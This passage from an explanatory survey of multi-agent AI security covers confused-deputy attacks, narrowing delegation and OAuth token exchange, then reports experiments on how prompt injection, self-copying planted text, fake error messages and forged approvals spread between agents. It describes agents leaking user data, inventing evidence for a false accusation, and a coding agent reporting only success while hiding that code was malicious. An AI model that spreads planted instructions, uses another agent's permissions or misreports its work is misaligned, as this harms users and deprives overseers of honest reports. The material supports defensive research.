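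Hardy traces the loss to a compiler that "runs with authority stemming from two sources". In the terms used for agents, both are permissions. The compiler should have used its own licence for the statistics and the customer's permissions for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which applied to each file. The operators added a command that let a program choose between the two, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer without permission to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

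An analyst who treated the customer and the compiler at Tymshare as one actor would see nothing wrong when that actor wrote to the billing file, because it had permission to do so. The attack depended on confusing the customer's permissions with the compiler's, and the single-actor model combines them. The model can therefore show that the billing file could be overwritten, but not that the customer had no right to overwrite it.

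Reid and colleagues describe the same failure between AI agents. An agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorized. In a variation, the first agent configures and launches a new agent to take the forbidden action. Naik and colleagues' attack on a staff database also fits this pattern, because the agents used a privileged user's access to carry out a stranger's instruction.

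AI agents are in a worse position than Hardy's compiler because a language model may not even keep track of where its instructions came from. The compiler kept track of which file name came from the customer, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system. Capabilities don't fully solve this problem. A planner that holds one capability for the customer list and another for outgoing mail can still email out the list because of something it read. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from these attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can affect what should be protected from it.

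### Delegation that can only narrow

If an agent could give a helper more permissions than it had, it could escape its own limits by delegating. A planner that may not read the customer list could start an agent that may, then ask it for the results. Delegation should therefore never add permissions. If G₀ is what the manager grants, G₁ what the planner receives and G₂ what the records agent receives, this rule requires G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀. *Bounded Agents* applies the rule to resources and damage budgets, but a grant can also have other limits.

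*DelegateGuard* (2026) starts from a root grant with five parts: the purpose, the labels on the data, the operations, the sinks (the places where data may go) and the number of times agents may delegate further. Each handoff may tighten any of these but can't loosen any. In the office, the manager's root grant might let agents read one named customer's record for an internal summary, send results only to the manager, and delegate one further time. The planner could let the records agent read that record and report back, with no right to delegate again. The planner couldn't authorise the mailer to send the record outside the firm, because the manager's grant didn't include an outside address.

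This limits the damage even if compromising either the planner or the records agent always compromises the other, because neither holds more authority than the manager's request required. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires every agent in a chain to be able to trace its authority cryptographically to a human grant.

The hardest step may be the first, turning the manager's typed sentence into a root grant. In *DelegateGuard*, a trusted component called a task adapter does this. If the adapter takes "get me what we have on Harris" to cover every customer called Harris, all later narrowing starts from a grant that is too wide. Even a chain of sensible limits may not behave as developers expect. Howell and Kotz, in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, extended the logic of Lampson and colleagues to restricted delegation, which they found had some surprising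 consequences in existing systems.

Withdrawing a grant is also difficult. Reid and colleagues describe orphaned instances, agents that keep running after someone has shut down their supervisor. Giving each grant an expiry time helps, because an orphan then loses its access unless someone renews it. But the orphan may already have copied a key or written a customer's details into shared memory. Yang and colleagues list revoking authority that has spread in this way as an open problem.

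### Recording who asked and who acts

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another on a user's behalf. The program presents a token, a piece of data that specifies what the program may do and often for whom. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies how a program can exchange one token for another to call a further service, and distinguishes two kinds of result.

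With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user. If the records agent impersonates the manager, the customer database can't distinguish the two and treats the agent as the manager whenever it uses that token. This deliberately merges two principals, but only in one direction, since the manager doesn't gain the agent's rights. A developer can also limit the merger to certain rights or a short time. With delegation, the token identifies both the agent and the manager, and it shows the database that the agent is acting for the manager.

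To get a delegation token, the program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The server checks both. The subject token can include a "may_act" field, which names a party eligible to act for that person. The new token has the manager in its "sub" field and the records agent in its "act" field. It can also have a narrower scope and expire quickly (after one minute, in one of the standard's examples).

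If the planner passed the job to the records agent, the token can record this by nesting one "act" field inside another. But under the standard, the receiving service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. The database would therefore treat a request the same way whether it came through the planner alone or through the planner and the reader, although an investigator could later see the difference. A firm that wants to block requests involving the reader has to enforce that somewhere else.

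The standard also doesn't require authorisation servers to issue tokens that name both parties. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token formats. Until developers agree on one, an agent's identity could be lost when a request moves between systems, leaving the last service with only the manager's name.

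### Adding permissions up, or requiring them jointly

An analyst adds up permissions to find a blast radius, but a guard deciding whether an agent may act for someone should require that both of them have permission. It should also check that the action falls within what the person asked for. If P(*u*) is what user *u* may do, P(*a*) is what agent *a* may do and G is what *u* delegated to *a*, then *a* may do for *u* only what lies in

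P(*u*) ∩ P(*a*) ∩ G

Compromise and authority need different rules. An attacker can do harm if any agent they can reach has permission to do it, but a legitimate action needs the consent of everyone whose rights it uses and should be stopped if even one permission is missing.

Suppose the firm has 10,000 customers and the sales manager may see the 200 in one region.

| Question | How to combine permissions | Answer |
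|---|---|---|
| What could an attacker who controls the planner do? | Union over the agents within reach | Read all 10,000 records and write to any outside address |
| What is the most the records agent may read for the manager? | Intersection of the manager's permissions and the agent's | 200 records |
| What may it read for this request? | The same intersection, limited to what the manager asked for | One record |

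A team that used the union to decide access would let the manager use the assistant to read 9,800 records that the firm had withheld. If it used the intersection to estimate damage, it would plan for the loss of one record when the attacker could take the whole list.

Surapani and colleagues make a similar separation with two graphs, one recording who delegated authority to whom and the other recording where information came from and where it can flow. A guard needs the first to determine what authority is available and the second to determine whether the text that prompted the action was allowed to invoke it. A mail server appears in both graphs because an agent needs authority to use it and may read a stranger's instructions there.

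Joint permission isn't enough. In the attack by Naik and colleagues, both the user and the agents had permission to see the private data, so a guard that checked only permissions would have let the data be sent. But that user hadn't asked for it to be sent, which is why the formula includes G. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that an action isn't secure or insecure in itself. The same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on whose instruction led to it and what the user wanted done.

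Siu and colleagues' framework requires that instructions come from authorised sources, that the agent pursues the user's objective, that each action serves that objective, and that information stays within permitted boundaries. To check all this, a guard would have to identify which pieces of text caused the action. Siu and colleagues treat this as an ideal, because a guard can only infer the causes from the workings of a neural network. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's stricter rule, which requires permission from every principal that influenced an action, has the same problem. For now, developers can enforce permissions more reliably than they can establish whose wishes an agent is following.

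It can also make sense to let an agent do things that its user can't do directly. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that lets a trusted machine read a program the user may only run, because the program's owner trusts the machine to run it without showing it to the user. Similarly, the firm might let the records agent tell an intern how many customers live in Leeds without letting the intern see their records. The database can have a rule for "records agent for intern" that allows only counting. Such an exception is safe only if the owner of the data has chosen it and trusts the agent to keep to it, and an agent that reads text from strangers may not deserve that trust.

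### Firms and other groups that act as one

Someone might object that people often treat a group as a single agent in matters of authority. A firm can own a building, sign a lease and sue or be sued in its own name, even as its staff change. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, because they form judgements and goals and act on them fairly consistently. Perhaps a group of AI agents can be a single agent in the same way.

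A multi-agent system can perhaps be treated as a single agent, but this wouldn't give its members one another's authority. Firms decide who may do what through explicit roles. A finance director may be able to sign a lease while a cashier can't, although both work for the same legal person. Courts may sometimes hold a firm to a deal that an employee only appeared to have authority to make. This protects the other party, but it doesn't mean that the employee followed the firm's rules or may now make similar deals.

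Lampson and colleagues chose to let any member of a group speak for it. They acknowledge that speaking for a group can mean other things, and that speaking for the US Congress requires majorities in both houses under set procedures. A senator who announces a new law on their own therefore speaks for neither Congress nor the other senators.

List and Pettit's own work gives a further reason not to confuse a group with its members. Suppose three employees decide on refunds, and the firm pays if the product was faulty and the customer complained in time. One employee thinks both conditions hold, one thinks only the first does, and one thinks only the second does. Each condition has two votes out of three, so a panel that reasons from its votes on the conditions must pay, even though two of its three members would refuse. Nobody could discover the panel's judgement by asking any one member. A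 cluster of AI agents that was a group agent in this sense would need a procedure for reaching its decisions, and one agent's approval would be an input to that procedure.

### When one grant can cover a whole cluster

A person can still legitimately authorise a whole cluster at once. The manager might allow the office assistant to read the firm's price list and use it in any reply to a customer, without caring which of the four agents looks it up. The manager has to be entitled to give that permission, know which agents belong to the cluster, and state what the permission is for. The members shouldn't be able to add agents to the cluster or extend the permission to agents outside it. An agent can't give another agent authority it lacks itself, however many others agree, so the OpenAI agents that coordinated among themselves in July 2026 could not have authorised one another to go beyond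 their task.

Because any member can use a joint grant, it should contain only what the manager would entrust to the most exposed member, which in the office assistant is the reader. The grant could therefore include the price list but not the customer database. The logs should still record which agent used the grant each time.

Sometimes a firm makes a joint grant without intending to. Lampson and colleagues note that a message encrypted with a shared key can be attributed only to the set of principals that know the key. If all four agents use one key, the manager can't give the records agent access to the database without also giving it to the reader. Here the single-actor model does help with a decision about authority, because the manager can use it to see that a permission meant for one agent will go to all four. The manager can then refuse the permission or insist on separate keys.

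### Separate authority doesn't prevent a shared compromise

Agents with separate authority can still be compromised together, so counting four such agents as four independent risks is the opposite mistake. Even if a team gives each agent its own key, records every delegation and checks both the user and the agent at every step, the reader agent can still send the planner a persuasive message. The records agent may then use its own key, with a valid token naming the manager, to run a query that a stranger suggested.

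Agents that belong to different organisations are the clearest case, because they have separate owners and rules and may answer to no common authority. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises one organisation's agent and inserts false but plausible data or instructions into its output, which another organisation's agent then trusts and acts on. Because each organisation keeps its own logs, the second may be unable to trace the bad decision to its source. The attack does not require the agents to share a key, an owner or a grant of authority. It is a scenario in a position paper, which does not show how often such attacks would succeed.

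Checks at each handoff can miss an attack that is visible only across the whole chain. Yang and colleagues describe a type of attack in which the system may accept an outside document, a specialist's task may look reasonable, and the final action may be valid for the agent that requested it. Separate keys and narrow permissions limit what each hijacked agent can do. To learn how often one hijacked agent leads to another, a team has to send planted instructions through the system and measure how far they get.

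## Experiments on how compromise spreads between agents

The calculation for the office assistant used an invented success rate for each handoff. Since 2024, researchers have measured such rates by compromising one agent in a test system and observing how many others become compromised. The results have ranged from hardly any of the other agents to almost all of them.

### The first simulated outbreaks

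Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. Each agent kept an album of images it had recently seen. In every round the agents paired off at random, and one member of each pair chose an image from its album, showed it to the other and asked a question about it. The researchers put an altered image into one agent's album. The alteration made agents likely to choose that image and to produce harmful text when they saw it. Each time an agent showed the image, the other agent saved a copy in its own album. After 27 to 31 rounds, the attack had infected nearly all of the million agents.

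Whether such an outbreak takes off depends on two rates. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a partner who lacks it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. In a large population,

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term contains a half because only half of the agents receive an image in any round. If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, and otherwise it falls to zero. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, three-quarters of the agents end up carrying the image, but if a defence lowers β to 0.2, the outbreak dies out. Population size hardly affects how long the spread takes. With β at 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. The single-actor model could therefore be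 nearly right or badly wrong about a million identical agents, depending on whether β is greater than 2γ. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that gets β below 2γ.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text instead of an image. They planted text in e-mails, web pages and PDF files, with instructions for each agent to copy it to the next. The agents ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and formed a chain, starting with one that read the document. The success rate was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation than when they saw all of it, because one agent that failed to copy the text could break the chain. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the planted text, yet the attack succeeded against it more often because GPT-3.5 tended to make mistakes when carrying out the instructions.

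Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. A single infected agent infected all 10 in about five turns, and all 50 in about 11. The infection spread this way only because the planted text also manipulated the score that agents used to decide which memories to recall. Without that manipulation, agents soon stopped recalling the text and the number infected fell to zero, which is roughly consistent with Gu and colleagues' threshold.

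### A laboratory run by seven agents

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory in which seven agents with different roles worked on a shared research task. Once work had begun, the researchers sent one agent a malicious message intended to make the laboratory's robot carry out a dangerous procedure. They chose the recipient at random but excluded the manager, who had influence over the others, and the robot engineer, who would probably have obeyed at once without spreading the message. They tested five OpenAI models, running each of 12 malicious messages three times, for a total of 36 runs per model under each defence.

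Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 42 of 180 runs (23%), and GPT-4o mini accounted for 18 of the 42. A team using the single-actor model would have planned for it to succeed in all 180. A run counted as safe if the robot never ran the procedure, even if several agents had obeyed the message, so the 23% doesn't measure how many agents were compromised. The agents also usually reworded the instruction for the next agent, so a filter that looks for known attack text would probably miss most of the later messages.

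Peigné and colleagues then tried four defences. Two added a safety instruction to every agent's prompt. The other two, which they called vaccines, gave every agent a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active one, in which it also works against the spread. To check whether the defences made agents less cooperative, the researchers separately sent agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted.

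| Defence | Runs without the harmful outcome | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions stopped some attacks but also made agents much less willing to help one another. One version of GPT-4o went from accepting 92% of the harmless requests to accepting 17%. With GPT-3.5, the instructions made the laboratory less safe. On average, the false memories did not make agents less willing to help, so they look like the better choice, but the margin of error is too wide to show that the active false memory was safer than the instructions. The researchers tested only simple attacks, and none from someone who knew about the defence. Accepting strange requests is also only a rough measure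 of good teamwork.

### Removing the link

When several agents misbehave in the same run, the first may have misled the others, or the same text may have compromised each one separately. Yang and colleagues propose distinguishing these cases by removing only the link between the agents and checking whether the harm persists, shrinks or disappears. Three of their four categories of security failure correspond to these results.

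An *inherited* failure stays much the same without the link between the agents. If the records agent follows planted text it read itself, cutting it off from the planner changes nothing. This result gives no reason to draw an arrow between the two agents, though both may still be compromised together for other reasons, such as a shared model.

An *interaction-amplified* failure can happen without the link, but the link makes it more likely, more lasting or more damaging. Most of the spread described in this section is probably interaction-amplified. In these cases, the size of the link's effect helps to show how accurate the single-actor model is.

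A *composition-induced* failure, such as leaking the customer list, occurs only when agents or steps combine. The single-actor model is most useful for these failures because it combines the agents' permissions, but it doesn't show which link to remove.

The last category, *structurally multi-agent*, covers failures of something that exists only between agents, such as an honest vote or the absence of collusion. Removing the link between agents would remove what researchers are testing, so they have to keep the agents connected and vary the relation between them. The single-actor model can't represent these failures, because merging the agents leaves nobody to collude with and reduces four votes to one.

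In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) in effect ran a link-removal test on two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They hid forged records among genuine files and asked 180 questions about a fictional world. Depending on the condition, the orchestrator searched the files itself, had to rely on a report from a cheaper sub-agent, or had to rely on a report from a sub-agent running the same model as the orchestrator. The forgeries had two flaws that a careful reader could spot, including a date earlier than that of the record they supposedly corrected.

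| Forgery, in Claude Code | Orchestrator alone | With a weaker sub-agent | With an equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False note from a senior archivist | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Several forged documents together | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| False correction with the flaws removed | 175 of 180 | 173 of 180 | Not tested |

The counts are of wrong answers that matched the forgery. The last forgery produced an inherited failure, because it fooled the orchestrator just as often without a sub-agent. The other two produced amplified failures, and the results with an equal sub-agent suggest that the weaker model, more than delegation itself, caused them. With Codex, the archivist's note fooled the orchestrator in none of 180 trials when it worked alone, 44 with a weaker sub-agent and one with an equal sub-agent.

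The paper's title overstates these results. When the weaker model in Claude Code read the several forged documents and answered alone, it was wrong 136 times, compared with 75 for the pair. The pair was far less reliable than the orchestrator but much more reliable than the weaker model. Whether linking the agents reduced reliability depends on which agent would otherwise have done the work, so a team running this test has to decide that first.

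In Wang and Mannby's most extreme result, an attacker misled a worker in a simulated chain, and the worker reported to an aggregator that never saw the original record. Once the worker was wrong, the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials, even when it ran on a strong model such as Claude Opus 5. When the researchers gave the aggregator the original record, it made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were as misled as before. With only one report and nothing to check it against, the aggregator could hardly have done better. It had also only accepted a false fact, and an attacker would need more than that to control its actions.

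Few studies compare a multi-agent system with a single agent. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of failures that could also occur with a single agent, but only six of those evaluations tested a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on several connected agents, but not whether the connection contributed to the failure.

### An outbreak on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. Each acted for a human and could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on other agents' posts. The researchers sent one agent a message asking it to hand over private data about its user's wallet and forward the request to another agent of its choice. The message reached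 all six agents in the test group, and every one complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 model calls, which the agents' users had to pay for.

In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation about another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. The attacker never posted anything, and nothing in the thread linked it to the accusation. Most of these agents were only joining in, so an attacker can get much of what it wants from agents it doesn't strictly control.

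A few agents slowed the attacks. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its user's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. The warnings spread through the same links as the attacks, and a model that merges all the agents into one compromised actor cannot represent this.

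Microsoft Research gives no success rates for these case studies. Six out of six is a striking result, but the group was small, and there was no comparison to show how much the protective agents achieved. Microsoft contrasts the platform with Magentic Marketplace, its earlier simulated market, where frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune to planted instructions. On the live network, even GPT-5 struggled. The two tests differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the network caused the difference, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's score in a simpler setting.

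### How often spread was nearly total

Compromise spread to nearly all agents when they readily copied what they received and had nothing independent to check it against. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports outbreaks among agents running on more recent models, in simulated populations of 30 that exchanged files. The attack reached 90–100% of agents running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% on Kimi-K2.6 and 60–80% on GPT-5.6 Luna. It infected only about one new agent every two time steps, a steady pace probably set by how often agents exchanged files. After 20 steps it had reached 28% of the Luna agents and 36–43% of the others. An operator who noticed by then could still have saved most of the population, which a team that wrote off all 30 agents at the start would have lost.

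Other systems were much more resistant. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system. Injections succeeded 31.2% of the time, or 4.2% with four defences built into the system's design. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one member of a six-agent coding team an ideology and told it to win over the rest. They counted an agent as infected only if its own memory file clearly promoted the ideology by the end. The belief that AI should dominate humans infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune.

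Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed ideologies down chains of up to ten agents that met briefly and then lost everything except their files. The message often kept spreading while its content changed. An argument for American dominance, for example, turned into remarks about the agents' dependence on a certain type of computer. The attacker's influence over what agents believed faded along the chain, whereas the single-actor model assumes that an attacker controls the last agent reached as fully as the first. Some messages avoided this loss of influence because they included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word.

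### Topology and shared memory

The arrangement of links, or topology, affected spread fairly predictably when the attack had to pass from agent to agent. As expected from the office assistant's arithmetic, adoption in the coding team was low if the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to persuade the others.

The effect of topology is harder to predict when the attack is a harmful request that the system divides among its agents. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examines this case. No agent starts out compromised. A malicious user asks for something harmful, and the researchers record whether the agents refuse or complete the task. They compared a single agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements on browser, coding and desktop tasks, using six models. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed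 in some of these arrangements. In a star, all messages go through an orchestrator. In a chain, each agent works on the previous one's output, and in a mesh, agents message one another directly.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
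| Star, shared memory | 33.0% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Mesh, shared memory | 8.0% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

The star was the worst of the three topologies for browser tasks and the best for the other two kinds of task. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a specialist in a star sees only a harmless-looking part of the request, such as an instruction to click a button, while each agent in a mesh sees the whole goal and can refuse it. In the coding chain, a harmful request may look like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the agent that writes the code. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

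Shared memory had no consistent effect either. It made the coding star worse and the coding mesh better, and barely changed the results for browser tasks. On desktop tasks, the rise from 13.6% to 18.2% in the mesh amounts to two more tasks out of 44. Other agents' records can help an agent recognise a harmful plan, but they can also help it carry the plan out. The risk in Lee and Tiwari's chain was different, because the shared history let planted text reach later agents even when one agent had failed to pass it on.

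Hagag and colleagues' results also show that testing one agent with all the group's permissions doesn't give an upper limit on how often the group will do harm. A team that treats its agents as a single actor might run that test and take the result as the worst case. For GPT-4o on browser tasks, the test would have shown 10% of the harmful tasks completed, but an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%.

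### When several agents were safer than one

In Hagag and colleagues' 36 comparisons using GPT-4o, the multi-agent arrangements completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27, fewer in seven and the same number in two. Five of the seven safer results were on browser tasks. There, an orchestrator that handed its plan to one executor completed 5% of the harmful tasks, half the single agent's rate, mainly because it refused more of them at the planning stage. The mesh completed 7% of the harmful tasks, so it was also slightly safer than the single agent, but it completed only 81% of legitimate tasks, compared with the single agent's 93%. When the mesh's agents shared memory, they completed 98% of legitimate tasks with almost no loss of safety. The other two safer results were on desktop tasks, where the difference was a single task.

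Stronger safety training often mattered more than how the agents were organised. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks under any arrangement. Splitting the work between two specialist agents raised Qwen3-VL's completion rate on the browser tasks from 9% to 40%.

Using several agents can also be safer, because the others don't repeat one agent's mistake. In a group chat described in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker got one agent to reveal a secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. This limited the spread of the compromise, but the secret had still leaked. If one leak is enough to cause the harm, each added agent that can reveal the secret gives the attacker another chance.

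### From test systems to deployed ones

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found that 42 had a fixed set of agents, while the other two allowed only limited creation of new ones under one administrator. Deployed agents, however, may start helpers, gain and lose access, and meet agents that belong to other firms. The evaluations provide little evidence about how a compromise would spread through such a changing population, or whether an operator could remove it afterwards from files and memories.

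The figures are also hard to compare. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations calculate an "attack success rate", but one may count compromised agents, another messages, and another whole runs. A 60% rate in one study could therefore describe a weaker attack than a 30% rate in another. Results also vary within a single study. When Wang and Mannby repeated a measurement on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

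A low attack success rate may reflect weak attacks more than secure agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent benchmark used in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), even without added defences. The paper warns against treating this as general immunity, because adaptive attackers have had some success against every frontier model in large tests. Repetition alone can also make an attack succeed. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, one prompt failed in all five trials against an orchestrator with sub-agents, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times.

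High rates can also mislead, because many test systems have no mail server that blocks customer data and no person who approves payments, and some give agents no way to check what others tell them. Wang and Mannby's forgeries didn't work in a code repository, where an agent could check the facts with a quick search. Yang and colleagues caution that a weakness shown in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems. Many of these experiments also stop once an agent has repeated a message or accepted a false claim, but an attacker who wants the customer list needs the records agent to use its own access to the database.

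## Tests of whether a compromised agent can use another agent's permissions

An attack can make an agent accept a false instruction or approval without any agent carrying out the forbidden action. Experiments that count only misled agents therefore overstate the damage when something blocks the action, but counting only completed actions misses agents that the attacker already influences. Safin and colleagues measured both outcomes in the same runs.

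### A reviewer that fails and an action that doesn't happen

Their test system had four agents that worked in a fixed order. The supervisor, which was ordinary code with no language model, started each task. The researcher retrieved and summarised documents, the validator decided whether to approve the task, and the executor carried it out on a database built from 1,000 real e-mail headers. The researcher and validator ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. The team wrote 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran the set three times.

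The executor could apply two checks before acting. The first used a signed token that covers a single task, works only once and shows that whoever approved the task held a secret key. The second used a "policy oracle", a separate program that determines, without relying on the validator's decision, whether a written policy permits the action on those resources.

The researchers tried two attacks. In the first, which they call memory poisoning, they replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals and signed them with the secret key. In the second, they left the validator unchanged and planted a document containing the claim that someone had already reviewed and approved the task.

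They scored each attack by the share of unsafe tasks that the executor carried out, and by a new measure, the Judgment Bypass Rate:

JBR = *N*_b / *N*_a

Here *N*_a is the number of attacked runs with an unsafe task, and *N*_b is the number of those in which the attack got past the validator's review.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
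|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The 100% bypass rate is true by construction because the forging routine never called the language model, so it is not evidence that validators are easy to fool. The top two rows do show that a completely compromised reviewer caused harm every time without the checks and never with them.

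When the researchers actually tried to fool the validator, they failed. The false approval made it so suspicious that it turned down about half of the legitimate tasks as well, so an attacker who only wanted to stop people working would have done quite well. (The checks don't explain the fall from 59.3% to 49.1%, because they act only after the validator has approved something. The rate simply varied a lot between runs.)

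To reduce this overblocking, the researchers added an observer, another call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval from the validator's input. The share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. But the validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, or roughly three of 72, all of which the executor's checks stopped. These approvals are the closest the study comes to showing the checks catch a real mistake by a language model.

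### Which check did the work

Safin and colleagues next removed the checks one at a time, with the validator replaced and the attacker still holding the key. The token alone gave no more protection than having no checks, while the policy oracle alone worked as well as both together. This is expected, because a signature shows who approved an action, not whether the action is allowed. A token should prevent an attacker without the key from forging approvals, but the experiment didn't test that. The experiment was also small, with one run of the 60 tasks under each condition.

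In the main tests, the policy copied the labels that the researchers used to score the results, so the 0% shows only that the executor enforced what it was given. They therefore repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels. The result was again 0%, although the same team wrote both policies.

The hand-written list matched the labels on all 60 tasks, so a simple list of permitted actions could exclude every unsafe task in the test. None of the tasks required the executor to recognise a harmful use of an action it was supposed to perform. Such a list wouldn't stop the office assistant's mailer from sending a fraudulent invoice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that their own rule has the same limit, noting that an adversary may use permissions it already holds without any escalation.

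For a team using the single-actor model, the experiment suggests a correction to the blast-radius formula. With the checks off, whoever controlled the validator could do whatever the executor could do, and counting the two agents as one was exactly right. With the policy oracle on, the attacker could get only what the policy let through. If C(*b*) is the set of actions that an independent check allows agent *b* to perform, the formula becomes:

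BR(*a*) = ⋃ (P(*b*) ∩ C(*b*)), over every agent *b* in R(*a*)

R(*a*), the set of agents that the attacker can reach, stays the same. The validator is still compromised, and so is the executor, in the sense that it will attempt whatever the validator approves. A team that recorded only completed harm would see no unsafe actions and might leave in place a validator that approves everything. If someone later loosened the policy, the executor could then carry out unsafe actions that the policy used to block.

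In tests of single agents, too, the agent's judgement fails more often than the full attack succeeds. *A2M* (2026) covers malicious tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. One defence it tested treated whatever outside tools returned as untrusted, marked local files as confidential, and checked each tool call against these labels. With this defence in place, an agent running on GLM-4.6 still made the call the attacker wanted over 80% of the time in three kinds of attack, but the attacks achieved their aim only 11–23% of the time. Containment was partial, unlike in the four-agent pipeline, so a team can't assume that a check outside the model will stop every attack.

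### Control-flow hijacking

Many multi-agent systems have no check of this kind, and one agent's report can be enough to make another agent use its permissions. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) call this control-flow hijacking in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. The control flow is the order in which the system calls its agents and tools, and an orchestrator usually decides it from the other agents' status reports and error messages. The attacker writes a web page or file that imitates an error message and suggests running some code to fix the error. The agent that reads it accurately reports what it read, and the orchestrator tries to fix the error by passing the code to an agent that can run it.

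The researchers tested five configurations of three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. They counted an attack as successful only if the system tried to run the attacker's code, so the success rates measure forbidden actions rather than failures of judgement. Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded in 45–64% of trials, depending on the configuration. These are the paper's averages across models, and a plain average of its figures for each model would be somewhat higher in four of the five configurations. Ordinary planted instructions from earlier research succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

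The agent that read the page generally didn't need to run programs itself, because the attack used the code-running agent's permissions. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with an error message in place of a file name. These systems were almost a single actor for an attacker with a web page, since one agent might execute anything another could read.

An individual agent's caution also did not protect the system. When the researchers directly asked GPT-4o to run malicious code, it refused 72% of the time and never complied, yet systems built on it ran the code from the web page in 58–90% of trials. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious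 and put warnings in it, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded.

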